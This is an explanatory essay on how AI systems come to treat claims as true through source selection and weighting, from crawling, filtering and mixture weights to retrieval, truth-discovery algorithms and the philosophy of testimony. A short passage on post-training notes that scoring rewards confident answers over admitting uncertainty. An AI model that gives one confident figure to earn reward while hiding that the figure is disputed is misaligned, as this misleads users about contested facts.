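# How AI systems encode truth through the selection and weighting of sources

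## Where an AI system's trust in sources is set

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer factual questions in fluent prose generated by a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word that might follow. Companies build these models from enormous collections of text, and many assistants also search the web before they answer. A source is the publisher, site, institution or person that published a text, such as a news agency, a ministry, an encyclopedia's volunteers or a stranger on a forum, as distinct from the claim the text makes.

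GenLaw, a group that studies generative AI and law, points out that no one can go through every item in a modern training set or know where each came from. Developers therefore can't check claims one at a time, so they mostly choose among sources and take in whatever claims those sources contain. A source's weight is how much it counts towards what a system treats as true. Sometimes a person sets this weight, but often it results from a series of decisions by people who never considered the claims it affects.

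In a hypothetical case, police break up a demonstration in a provincial capital. The interior ministry reports 12 deaths, the state news agency carries the figure, and several hundred websites reprint the agency's story. A small human-rights group collects the names of the dead from hospitals and families and publishes a list of 74 on its own site. Two years later, a user asks an AI assistant how many people died.

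### From the web to the training corpus

Developers collect much of their training text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. Site owners are the first to influence what is collected, because they can give crawlers instructions in a text file called robots.txt. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company uses GPTBot to crawl for training and OAI-SearchBot to crawl for search, and site owners can set permissions for each independently. The human-rights group could therefore allow its list in ChatGPT's search answers but not in training, or the reverse. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, lets site owners signal separately whether their content may be used for search, as input to an AI answer, or for training.

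On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a shared robots.txt instruction against AI training, which an Anthropic engineer had drafted. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start on February 1, 2027 and that Google plans to start early that year. Sites that use the instruction to refuse training at Google will also be left out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. OpenAI calls the effort voluntary in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (2026).

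Developers also choose what to collect, and they pay for some of it. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, mention Reddit's licensing deals with OpenAI and Google, reportedly worth $60 to $70 million each. Both licensing deals and crawler settings apply to the source, and at this stage no one has considered either death toll. But if the volunteer who runs the group's website pasted in a template that blocks all crawlers, the figure of 74 may already be missing from the corpus, unless another site repeated it.

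The crawled text then goes through filters. According to GenLaw, dataset creators first accept or reject whole sources, then run automatic filters over individual documents. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents enter the training corpus. One popular kind is trained on text from Wikipedia or books as examples of high quality and text from the general internet as examples of low quality. Its builders choose the high-quality sources, and the classifier scores each document by how closely it resembles them. A news agency dispatch in standard prose would probably pass. A bare table of names, ages and hospital wards might not, and a filter against toxic content could remove the accompanying testimony. The higher figure would then be excluded because of the page's format, even though no one had doubted the figure itself.

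Teams also remove duplicates, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. When hundreds of sites have reprinted a news agency's story, this step reduces the exact copies to one document. Versions that an editor has reworded are more likely to remain, and each of them counts as a separate document.

Next, developers set a mixture weight for each whole group of sources, such as news, encyclopedias or forums. The weight is the group's share of the training text, which can differ from its share of the available text. Some developers publish their weights. Developers often have little evidence for these choices, because comparing mixtures properly would mean training a large model many times, which is too expensive. GenLaw acknowledges that dataset creators make many such decisions without much validation.

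### What training leaves in the model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside the network, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the text in the corpus. No person decides anything about the demonstration at this stage.

A simplified calculation shows how the weighting of sources affects a disputed fact. Suppose that 100 passages in the corpus complete the sentence "The number of people killed was", and that 80 of them give 12 and 20 give 74. A model that fitted the corpus perfectly would assign those continuations probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the developer doubles the weight of the sources that give 74, that number appears 40 times in 120 and its probability rises to a third, without any new evidence about the deaths.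 The probabilities also depend on how the sentence opens, so the model has no single figure for the death toll. If the sentence opens with "According to hospital records", the same model may well rank 74 first, because those words tend to appear with that number in the corpus.

Nobody can look up a demonstration's death toll inside a model and find a source and a note on whether anyone verified it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that statements in pretraining text carry no true-or-false labels; the model gets only examples of fluent language. A model learns spelling reliably from enough text because spelling follows patterns, but a death toll follows none. The grammar of the reports doesn't show which number is right, and the corpus contains only evidence of who wrote which number, how often, and in what context.

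In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan illustrates this with an easier question. Someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets "Neil Armstrong" has, strictly, asked which words tend to follow those words in human writing. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" knowledge as an encyclopedia does. But an editor can find and correct a line in an encyclopedia, while knowledge in a model's parameters is often less transparent and harder to edit safely, according to the survey *Learning to Remember* (2026). Unlike ordinary models, some experimental designs, including *Co-LMLM* (2026), move facts out of the parameters into a separate store that people can edit.

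This can be taken too far. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) rejects the reductionist reading that some people gave the earlier paper. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's page, cites evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals that predict whether an answer is accurate. Such a signal might help separate a well-attested answer from a guess, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the answer, and where the corpus leans heavily to one side, the signal may be biased the same way.

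Post-training comes later and uses examples, ratings or rewards to shape how the model answers. This is the first stage at which somebody may judge the claim itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward the outputs that people prefer. A rater comparing two draft answers might look up the demonstration, find 12 on the first few sites, and mark the draft that doesn't say 12 as wrong. If the company's guidelines specify which references raters should rely on, the verdict on the claim depends on the company's decision about sources.

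Automatic rewards suit tasks such as mathematics and computer code, where a program can test the result. To grade a death toll, the program needs an answer key, which someone took from a source. Most tests also give no credit for "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues observe, so developers who train for good scores encourage giving one confident number over admitting that the number is disputed.

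### What the system looks up

A finished model, such as GPT-5, is one component of a product. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Retrieval means finding outside documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model to base its answer on.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, set out an early version in which the arithmetic is still visible. Their system searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which they had cut into 21 million short passages. For a question x and a possible answer y, one variant summed over the best-matching passages z:

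P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

The term P(z | x) rises with how well a passage matches the question, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives the answer when it has that passage. Suppose the search returns two reworded agency reports that give the number 12, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4, and the human-rights group's list, which gives a different number, with a weight of 0.1. If the model copies the number in each passage, the answer 12 gets a probability of 0.9. No term in the formula stands for reliability. The researchers had already dealt with reliability for all passages at once by including only Wikipedia in the index.

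Commercial assistants search the open web and typically give the model several documents together, so outsiders have no such sum to inspect. The assistant's software turns the user's question into search queries, and whoever runs the search index determines which pages those queries can reach. A ranking algorithm then orders the candidates using signals its engineers chose: relevance to the query and perhaps the site's standing. The ranking is mostly a decision about pages and their publishers. A page that ranks too low to reach the model cannot affect the answer, however good its evidence.

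The change that determines which sources an AI system cites may even happen at another company. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from roughly 10 percent to around 2 percent in September 2025. Klonick and DiResta write that one prominent explanation was a technical change at Google Search that limited how many results outside tools could fetch at once. Other analysts doubted that this could explain the whole drop.

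Nothing compares the two numbers until the model writes its answer. The model may give 12, 74, or both with attribution. The outcome depends on habits from post-training, the developer's standing instructions, how many of the documents agree, and possibly a source preference, which is a tendency to favour a claim because of the name beside it. The decision is now about the claim, though the source can still affect it.

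What a model learned in training may disagree with what the system finds when it searches. Suppose the model learned that 12 people died in an event, and a commission of inquiry reports after training has ended that 61 did. Without search, the assistant may still answer 12. With search, it may find the report and answer 61, or it may stick with 12. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, which means that documents disagree with each other or with what the model learned in training. Such conflicts can also arise because a site can block the crawler that gathers training data and admit the one used for search, or the reverse, and because the weight a source is given in training doesn't affect its search ranking.

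Retrieval is easier to update, since an operator can replace documents without retraining the model, but a newly fetched document may itself be old. Klonick and DiResta give the example of Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. As of August 2026, it appeared not to have updated any article since April 24, and other AI systems had cited it widely.

### Admission, weight and conflict

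The pipeline involves three kinds of decisions about sources. Admission decisions are yes or no, and they determine whether the crawler may collect a source, whether the filter keeps it, and whether the search index includes it. Weighting is a matter of degree. Developers adjust a source's weight through mixture shares and ranking, and reprints change it unintentionally. Decisions about conflicts come at answer time, when the system has two different numbers for the same claim and has to handle the disagreement.

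A source can do well at one stage and badly at another. A human-rights group's reports might carry almost no weight in the training corpus, yet rank first in a search and prevail in the answer. The order of the stages also matters. A developer can instruct an assistant to weigh official and independent reports even-handedly, but the instruction has no effect on a report that the search never returned. Complaints that an assistant "believes the government" therefore need to be sorted by stage before anyone can act on them, because a blocked crawler and a model that defers to ministries need very different remedies.

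### Explicit, auditable, contestable

A source choice is explicit if someone has written it down, as in a robots.txt line that disallows GPTBot. The ministry's advantage over the human-rights group in pretraining was implicit, because it resulted from filters, reprints and mixture shares and was not written down anywhere.

A choice is auditable if outsiders can check it. The sources chosen for The Pile, a public training dataset from 2020, are auditable because its creators released a datasheet describing how they made it, and anyone with a copy can search the dataset for the list of 74 names. In GenLaw's view, though, the datasheet answers only a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask. The choice of training data for the big commercial models is not auditable. No major operator tells publishers which URLs it took for training, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers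 from sites that disallow training*. A company may well keep such a list internally, which would make its choice explicit but still not auditable.

A choice is contestable if those it affects can challenge it and get it changed. When a Wikipedia article gives only the ministry's figure, a reader can object on the public talk page, produce the hospital list, and perhaps get the text changed. Reddit had no comparable route in August 2026, when its share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from a steady 3.83 percent to about 0.5 percent within days. The figures come from the analytics company Promptwatch, and Klonick and DiResta write that nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure why the share fell. Publishers can use robots.txt to withdraw their sites, but not to demand inclusion or a higher rank.

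### What each kind of evidence can answer

Theory can establish when agreement and disagreement among sources are enough to infer which sources are reliable, and when several hundred reprints would prevent that inference. Some developers publish their training recipes, which show what data they included and in what proportions. Corpus studies count what open collections contain, including state media, but they don't show how the text affected a model. To find that out, researchers need controlled experiments in which they change who reports the 12 deaths, or how often, while holding everything else fixed, and check whether the model's answer changes.

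Auditors put questions to deployed assistants and record which sources they cite, which can reveal the effects of a ranking decision but not the reason for it. Policy documents describe what developers and governments want answers to be based on, but not whether the systems comply. Transparency tests check whether an outsider could trace the figure of 12 back to the data behind it. Records of disputes show whether the human-rights group could get anything changed after it found that its list was being ignored.

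## Theory: inferring truth from sources that disagree

The question of whether more than 50 people died at the demonstration has two possible answers, so it is easier to analyse than the exact toll. Suppose several sources answer it, and we already know how often each is right.

### Weighting sources of known reliability

A source that is right with probability p answers yes with probability p if yes is true, and with probability 1 − p if no is true. Its yes therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p), and its no divides them by the same number. If both answers were equally likely at the start and the sources make their mistakes independently, these factors simply multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so that each source in effect casts a vote of weight

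w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the side with the larger total is more likely to be right. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other decision rule errs less often under these conditions, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains.

One source that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20, using natural logarithms. Five sources that are right 60 percent of the time have weights of 0.41 each and 2.03 together, so the single source narrowly outvotes them, with odds of about 1.2 to 1 in its favour. A sixth such source raises the group's weight to 2.43, enough to outvote the single source. But if five of the six copied their answer from the other one, the group counts as one source with a weight of 0.41, and the odds in favour of the single source are 6 to 1.

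*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that a source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A source that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its support for a claim counts as evidence against the claim. If there are only two sources, both better than chance, the more accurate one determines the result. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that the pair is then right exactly as often as its better member.

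### Independence and copying

The rule requires sources to be independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one source's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Two hospitals that count bodies in their own morgues are close to independent, but websites that reprint a news agency's report are not independent of the agency, because they repeat its mistakes.

The difference between independent and repeated signals grows with the number of sources. If 101 independent sources are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time, an effect that Condorcet's jury theorem describes. If all 101 repeat the same signal, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, and *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an example in which adding voters never improves on that figure. A language model with a repetition bias, which favours a claim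 because it appears more often, treats repeated signals as if they were independent.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between specialists, shows that a source that follows another may add no evidence even if it doesn't copy everything. Suppose a website reprints 80 percent of a news agency's true stories and 80 percent of its false ones. A reprint then adds no evidence beyond the agency's own report. But if an editor checks the stories first, and reprints 80 percent of the true ones and 40 percent of the false ones, each reprint doubles the odds that the story is true.

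*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra does follow from its condition, but how often real followers meet that condition is an open question. For instance, people may have chosen whom to follow because of a good record, in which case the size of the following is some evidence about the leader.

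A related dispute is over what to assume when nobody knows who copied whom. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may treat experts as independent until there is evidence to the contrary, and so may give weight to the number who agree. Goldman replied that people who work in one field very often draw on the same third party, so independence is a poor default. Goldman's answer looks safer on the web, where falsehoods spread from source to source. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues list examples in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs.

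### Estimating reliability and truth together

The reliabilities are usually unknown in advance and have to be estimated from data. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* shows that this weakens the guarantee. If we treat the reliabilities as fixed but unknown, no rule for estimating them and deciding which answer to accept is best in every case.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and the true answer is unavailable. Their method uses a guess at each observer's error rates to calculate how probable each possible answer is, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize.

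The method can also give an observer different error rates for different true answers, which a single p cannot express. For example, a ministry might admit to more than 50 deaths in 20 percent of the cases where they occurred, and announce them falsely in 1 percent of the others. Its admission would multiply the odds of a toll above 50 by 20, while its denial would lower them only to about four fifths of what they were, because the ministry would probably deny the deaths even if they had occurred.

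Computer scientists call such methods truth discovery when they apply them to conflicting sources. A simple version starts by giving every source one vote. The belief in a claim is its share of the votes, and the trust in a source is the average belief in its claims. In the next round, each source's vote has a weight equal to its trust. The table applies this method to an example adapted from *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery* (Singleton and Booth, 2022). Two of the four sources report the deaths at the demonstration, and all four report the arrests.

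| Source | Deaths | Arrests | Trust after round 1 | Trust after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 12 | 30 | 0.375 | 0.263 |
| Human-rights group | 74 | 210 | 0.625 | 0.738 |
| Lawyers' association | no report | 210 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| Court registry | no report | 210 | 0.750 | 0.850 |

In round 1, belief in each of the two death tolls is 0.5, while belief is 0.75 for 210 arrests and 0.25 for 30. The group reported the more popular number of arrests, so trust in the group rises above trust in the agency. In round 2, this higher trust breaks the tie about deaths by raising belief in 74 to 0.625. Belief in 210 arrests rises to 0.85.

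If eight websites reprint both of the agency's figures, 12 deaths gets nine of ten votes in round 1 and 30 arrests gets nine of twelve. Trust in the agency is then 0.825 and trust in the group falls to 0.175. In round 2, belief in 12 deaths reaches 0.98, even though the reprints added no new evidence about the demonstration.

TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, is a well-known method of this family. It scores a claim by the probability that at least one of the sources supporting it is right, and ignores the sources that contradict it. Three sources with a trust of 0.6 would give a claim a score of 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. If three equally trusted sources supported a rival claim, it would also score 0.94, although only one of the two claims can be true. TruthFinder's designers knew about this overconfidence and scaled the scores down with a dampening factor, which also had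 to compensate for any copying between sources.

### Finding the copies

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presented a way to detect copying between sources by looking at the false values they share. Two good sources will often share true values because there is only one truth to find, but they will rarely share the same false value, since there are many ways to be wrong.

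Suppose that each source errs 20 percent of the time, that each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80 percent of its values. The probability that two sources give the same wrong answer is 0.004 if they are independent and 0.161 if one copies the other. Each shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 40, while each shared true value multiplies them by only 1.2. Each disagreement cuts the odds to a fifth. With two possible wrong answers instead of ten, the factor for a shared error drops from 40 to about 8, so the test works best on questions with many possible wrong answers, such as exact death tolls.

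By the same logic, independent agreement on a number is stronger evidence than independent agreement on a yes-or-no answer. With n equally likely wrong answers, the weight of a source with accuracy A becomes ln(nA/(1 − A)), which Dong and colleagues reduce according to the probability that the source copied. With ten wrong answers, a source with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 4.50 and one with accuracy 0.6 has a weight of 2.71. Two of the weaker sources now outweigh the stronger one if they independently give the same number.

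To count shared errors, the algorithm needs to know which values are errors, and to identify the errors it needs to know who copied. It therefore estimates both in rounds. The researchers' example has five sources, S1 to S5, that give the employers of five computer scientists. S4 and S5 copied from S3 and introduced some changes. A plain majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong, and TruthFinder accepts everything S3 gives. The new algorithm starts by assuming that every source is 80 percent accurate, and revises its estimates as follows:

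| Source | Correct values | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 5 of 5 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| S2 | 3 of 5 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| S3 | 2 of 5 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| S4 | 2 of 5 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| S5 | 1 of 5 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

By round 4, all five employers are right. This result depends on checking for copying from the first round. Otherwise a widely copied source wins that round, the algorithm treats its errors as true, and the copies then appear to share only true values. Several hundred reprints of a death toll could have this effect. The algorithm has no general guarantee of converging and can alternate between two answers. The researchers left the exact condition for convergence as an open problem.

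### Why agreement needs a trusted starting point

Suppose six sources agree on each of a hundred yes-or-no questions, and a seventh gives the opposite answer every time. The six may always be right, or they may always be wrong and the seventh right. Both explanations predict the same reports, so another thousand questions of this kind would not show which is correct. In general, replacing every reliability p with 1 − p and every true answer with its opposite leaves the probability of the reports unchanged.

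Something from outside the reports has to break this symmetry. The copying model of Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava assumes that an independent source is more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. That is often reasonable. When there are many possible wrong answers, independent mistakes scatter while true answers coincide. But mistakes with a common origin, such as a ministry's press release or an outdated reference book, don't scatter. If most sources share such a mistake, an algorithm that assumes its sources are good will rate the majority as reliable and the dissenters as poor. Coherent errors like these are also a problem when language models learn from text.

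A few questions with independently verified answers can settle the matter, because the six sources will get them either right or wrong. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) tried a large-scale version of this at Google. They wanted to score websites by the correctness of their facts instead of by popularity signals such as PageRank, which rates a page by the links to it. Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion simple statements, such as those giving a person's nationality, from more than two billion pages. The model then estimated the truth of the statements and the accuracy of the sites together.

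Many of the errors came from the extraction programs rather than the websites. In the paper's illustration, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American and two as Kenyan, but faulty extraction yields 12 readings for each country. The model estimated the programs' reliability separately so that a site wouldn't lose trust because a program had misread it.

By default, the model started with an accuracy of 80 percent for every site. When the researchers instead set the initial accuracies by comparing each site's statements with Freebase, a database of facts that they treated as authoritative, the average squared error of the model's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. This is good evidence that the starting point matters, but weaker evidence that the new one brought the model closer to the truth. Freebase also supplied more than half of the answer key for the test, so an error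 in Freebase would have counted as true in both places.

The comparison with popularity depends less on Freebase. The researchers took 100 sites with trust scores above 0.9 and checked samples of their statements by hand. They judged 85 trustworthy, and only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. The researchers wrote that detecting copying among billions of sources was still an open problem.

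Researchers who compare truth-discovery methods also need trusted answers, but they usually have few. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) reports that the verified samples generally cover less than 10 percent of a dataset. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) tested twelve methods on artificial data, with every correct answer known, and found that having few verified answers biases the comparison.

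### What such methods can have at once

Singleton and Booth studied the problem without relying on known correct answers. They borrowed a technique from voting theory: write down axioms, the properties any reasonable method should have, and prove which of them are compatible. They found a set of axioms that only plain vote counting satisfies, and used this result to prove that no method can satisfy a certain combination of the axioms.

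The table of deaths and arrests shows how reasonable requirements can conflict. If a method must judge the death toll only by reports of deaths and ignore the sources' names, it has to rank 12 and 74 equally. But if it must also prefer the claim from the more trustworthy source, it has to rank 74 higher. Counting votes keeps each question separate but ignores how trustworthy the sources are. The iterative methods use trustworthiness, so what a source wrote about arrests affects whether its death toll prevails.

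Singleton and Booth also examined Sums, a well-known method that adds up beliefs, whereas the method used in the table above averages them. To their surprise, Sums failed some of their more fundamental axioms, and they proposed changes that partly repair it. In their own example, with the four sources in the table, Sums gives the human-rights group a trust score of 1 and the lawyers and the court registry 0.71 each. All three agree about the arrests, and the group scores higher only because it made one more claim, so a prolific publisher would gain a much larger advantage.

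Their theorems assume that sources act in good faith and neither collude nor copy each other. A method that passed every test could therefore still fail when several hundred sources reprint the same text.

### Trust without proof

Any justification for giving Freebase its role comes from yet another source. Philosophers have long debated this circularity under the name of testimony. Gelfert (2018) observes in *Testimony* that most of them agree that people learn a great deal from what others tell them, but disagree about how and when they do.

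Reductionists, in a tradition that goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer has a right to believe what people say unless there is a reason for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the arguments on both sides.

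The reductionists' best argument is that the opposing view permits gullibility. If readers didn't need positive reasons to trust a source, they would be justified in believing an anonymous blogger simply because they knew nothing against the blogger. Some non-reductionists reply that readers must also watch for signs that a source is unreliable. That rules out carelessness, but an alert reader may find no signs either way on an unfamiliar page, and would then still be justified, on this view, in believing it without evidence.

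Non-reductionists object that hardly anyone could meet the reductionists' demand. To check Alice's reports I may need Bill's word, and to check Bill's I may need Carly's, until I either return to Alice or go on for ever. Nobody has time to verify much of history or medicine in person, and a three-year-old can't check whether a parent is reliable. Local reductionists answer that a hearer only needs reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular subject. Someone whose friend reports getting a puppy can visit and look, and after a few such visits has a record of the friend's reliability. Goldman adds that small children may have more evidence than it seems, since they can often see the thing an adult is talking about. Local reductionism works less well for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel and seems justified in believing the reply. Some philosophers therefore combine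 the two views and require reasons from adults but not from young children.

The dispute matters most when only one source addresses a question. Goldman points out that a default right to believe doesn't help when two sources contradict each other, because nobody can be entitled to believe both. In that case, each side of the dispute has to look for evidence about the sources.

Goldman considers five places where a layperson could find such evidence when two experts disagree. The layperson can listen to the experts' arguments and may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, though a polished debater can fake this. The layperson can also see which side other experts take, though the problem of copying applies here. Credentials and third-party ratings help too, but they ultimately rest on agreement among experts. The experts' interests are often easier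 to find out. Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors.

The fifth place to look, which Goldman thinks may be the best, is an expert's track record. Some expert claims become easy for a layperson to check later, even though judging a track record seems to require expertise. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right shows expertise, and can then vouch for students and colleagues. This offers a way out of the circle, because the layperson can make the first check by observation. Track records are less useful for a massacre, because ordinary observers may never be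 able to verify a disputed death toll.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that a layperson can lack those reasons and still have good reasons to think that the expert has them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges the whole idea of choosing between experts by assessing their reliability, but grants that the alternative, leaving novices to settle the issue alone, is extremely unpromising.

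### Topics and the price of errors

A source's track record is useful only if it applies to the question at hand. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker objected to treating testimony as one category, since the same friends can be dependable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. Suppose a state news agency publishes 990 routine facts, such as football scores and exchange rates, and gets 99 percent right. It also publishes ten politically sensitive claims and gets one right. Its overall accuracy is 98 percent, which gives it a weight of about 3.9, but its weight on sensitive claims should be −2.2.

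Scoring each topic separately would fix this, but ten claims provide little evidence, and someone has to decide which claims are sensitive. In the Google study, 74 percent of web addresses yielded fewer than five statements. The researchers tried merging sources with too little data into larger ones from the same site. This lowered the error when the model started from its default assumptions and raised it slightly when the model started from Freebase. A designer can therefore use statistics to detect when a category has become too small to measure, but needs to know about the agency and its government to judge whether its accuracy about football predicts its accuracy about police shootings.

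The formulas also treat all mistakes alike, and many assume that each question has one correct answer. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that when a question has several correct answers, such as who wrote a book, a single accuracy score cannot distinguish a source that adds wrong names from one that leaves out right ones. The same problem arises with lists of the dead. Suppose 61 people died. The ministry names 12 of them, while the human-rights group names all 61 and adds 13 people who survived. All of the ministry's names are correct, compared with 82 percent of the group's, but the ministry lists only a fifth of the dead.

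Which list is better depends on how bad each error is, and the same is true of the yes-or-no question about 50 deaths. If an editor thinks reporting a massacre that didn't happen is three times as bad as missing one that did, the editor should print the story only if the votes for yes lead by at least log 3, or 1.10. In the opening example, the source at 0.9 leads its five opponents by only 0.17, so even if that source says yes, this editor should not print the story. An editor who thinks missing a real massacre is three times as bad as reporting a false one should print it even after the sixth opponent joins.

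## Published training recipes: quality filters and mixture weights

Truth-discovery methods give more weight to sources that have been right more often. Language model developers also weight their sources, using quality filters and mixture weights, and some publish their methods. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is an early and well-documented example.

### GPT-3's filter

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe how they filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They first chose examples of high-quality text: Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages OpenAI had gathered from links in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. They used unfiltered Common Crawl pages as the contrast.

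They then trained a logistic regression classifier to tell the two sets apart. Logistic regression gives each word a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights of the words on a page, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means the page's vocabulary is much like that of the chosen examples.

The last step was to decide which scores were good enough. The simplest filter has a fixed cut-off, but the GPT-3 team wanted to let some unusual pages through, so they added an element of chance. For a page with score s, their program drew a random number and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 − s. With the distribution they chose, the probability of keeping the page works out as

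P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

The program always kept a page with a score of 1. The probability of keeping a page was 42 percent at a score of 0.9, 2.6 percent at 0.5, and about 1 in 500 at 0. The filtered text totaled 570 gigabytes. The program never compared a page's claims with any other evidence.

### How mixture weights repeat a source

Developers measure text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If a group of sources contains N tokens and has a mixture weight of r in a training run of S tokens, the run passes over that group rS/N times. GPT-3's run was 300 billion tokens long, and its published mixture looked like this:

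| Source in GPT-3 | Passes | Mixture weight | Available (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.4 | 3% | 3 |
| WebText2 | 2.9 | 22% | 19 |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 8% | 12 |
| Filtered Common Crawl | 0.44 | 60% | 410 |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 8% | 55 |

Most rows agree with the formula, allowing for rounding. The exception is WebText2, an enlarged WebText, whose size and weight imply about 3.5 passes instead of 2.9. The researchers say they sampled more often from the datasets they "view as higher-quality", but they give no measurement of accuracy to support that view.

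The difference in passes can give a claim more exposure in training than a rival that appears on more pages. If one claim appears on 1,000 Wikipedia pages and a rival claim appears on 5,000 pages of the filtered crawl, training goes over the first about 3,400 times and the second about 2,200 times. The first claim gets 61 percent of the exposure with a fifth as many pages. More than half of the 5,000 crawled pages are never used in training.

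The filter added to Wikipedia's advantage over web pages. A web page with a score of 0.9 had a 42 percent chance of entering the corpus and then a 44 percent chance of being used in training, so it was used 0.19 times on average. A Wikipedia page was used 18 times as often as that, and about 300 times as often as a web page with a score of 0.5.

Learning doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to exposure. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed a small, fact-rich dataset into ordinary web text, using models of up to a billion parameters, and reports that what a model learns can change abruptly with the mixture. The ratio of 3,400 to 2,200 compares exposures, so a model's probabilities for the two claims may differ by more or less than that.

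### Whose pages passed

A filter that scores vocabulary might still favour accurate sources if they use different words from inaccurate ones. Gururangan, Card and colleagues tested this in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, with public substitutes for WebText and the books, and scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with high ratings for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets with low ratings.

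The test showed that the filter couldn't distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. Its scores for articles from the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value implies that at any cut-off, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that passed would have differed by no more than about two percentage points. Because the ratings applied to outlets, and unreliable outlets also print accurate stories, the test doesn't show how the filter would treat a true article and a false one on the same event.

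The same researchers scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores, though the individual effects were small. Scores were about one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores.

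Subject and style made more difference. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces with words such as "I" and "you" scored 5 points lower. If that pattern holds outside school newspapers, a witness statement that begins "I saw the police open fire" is at a disadvantage against a ministry's press release.

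In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They found 10.3 million websites with a page where the owners describe themselves, and extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations. They then ran another page from each site through ten filters from earlier language-model projects, six for quality and four for identifying English.

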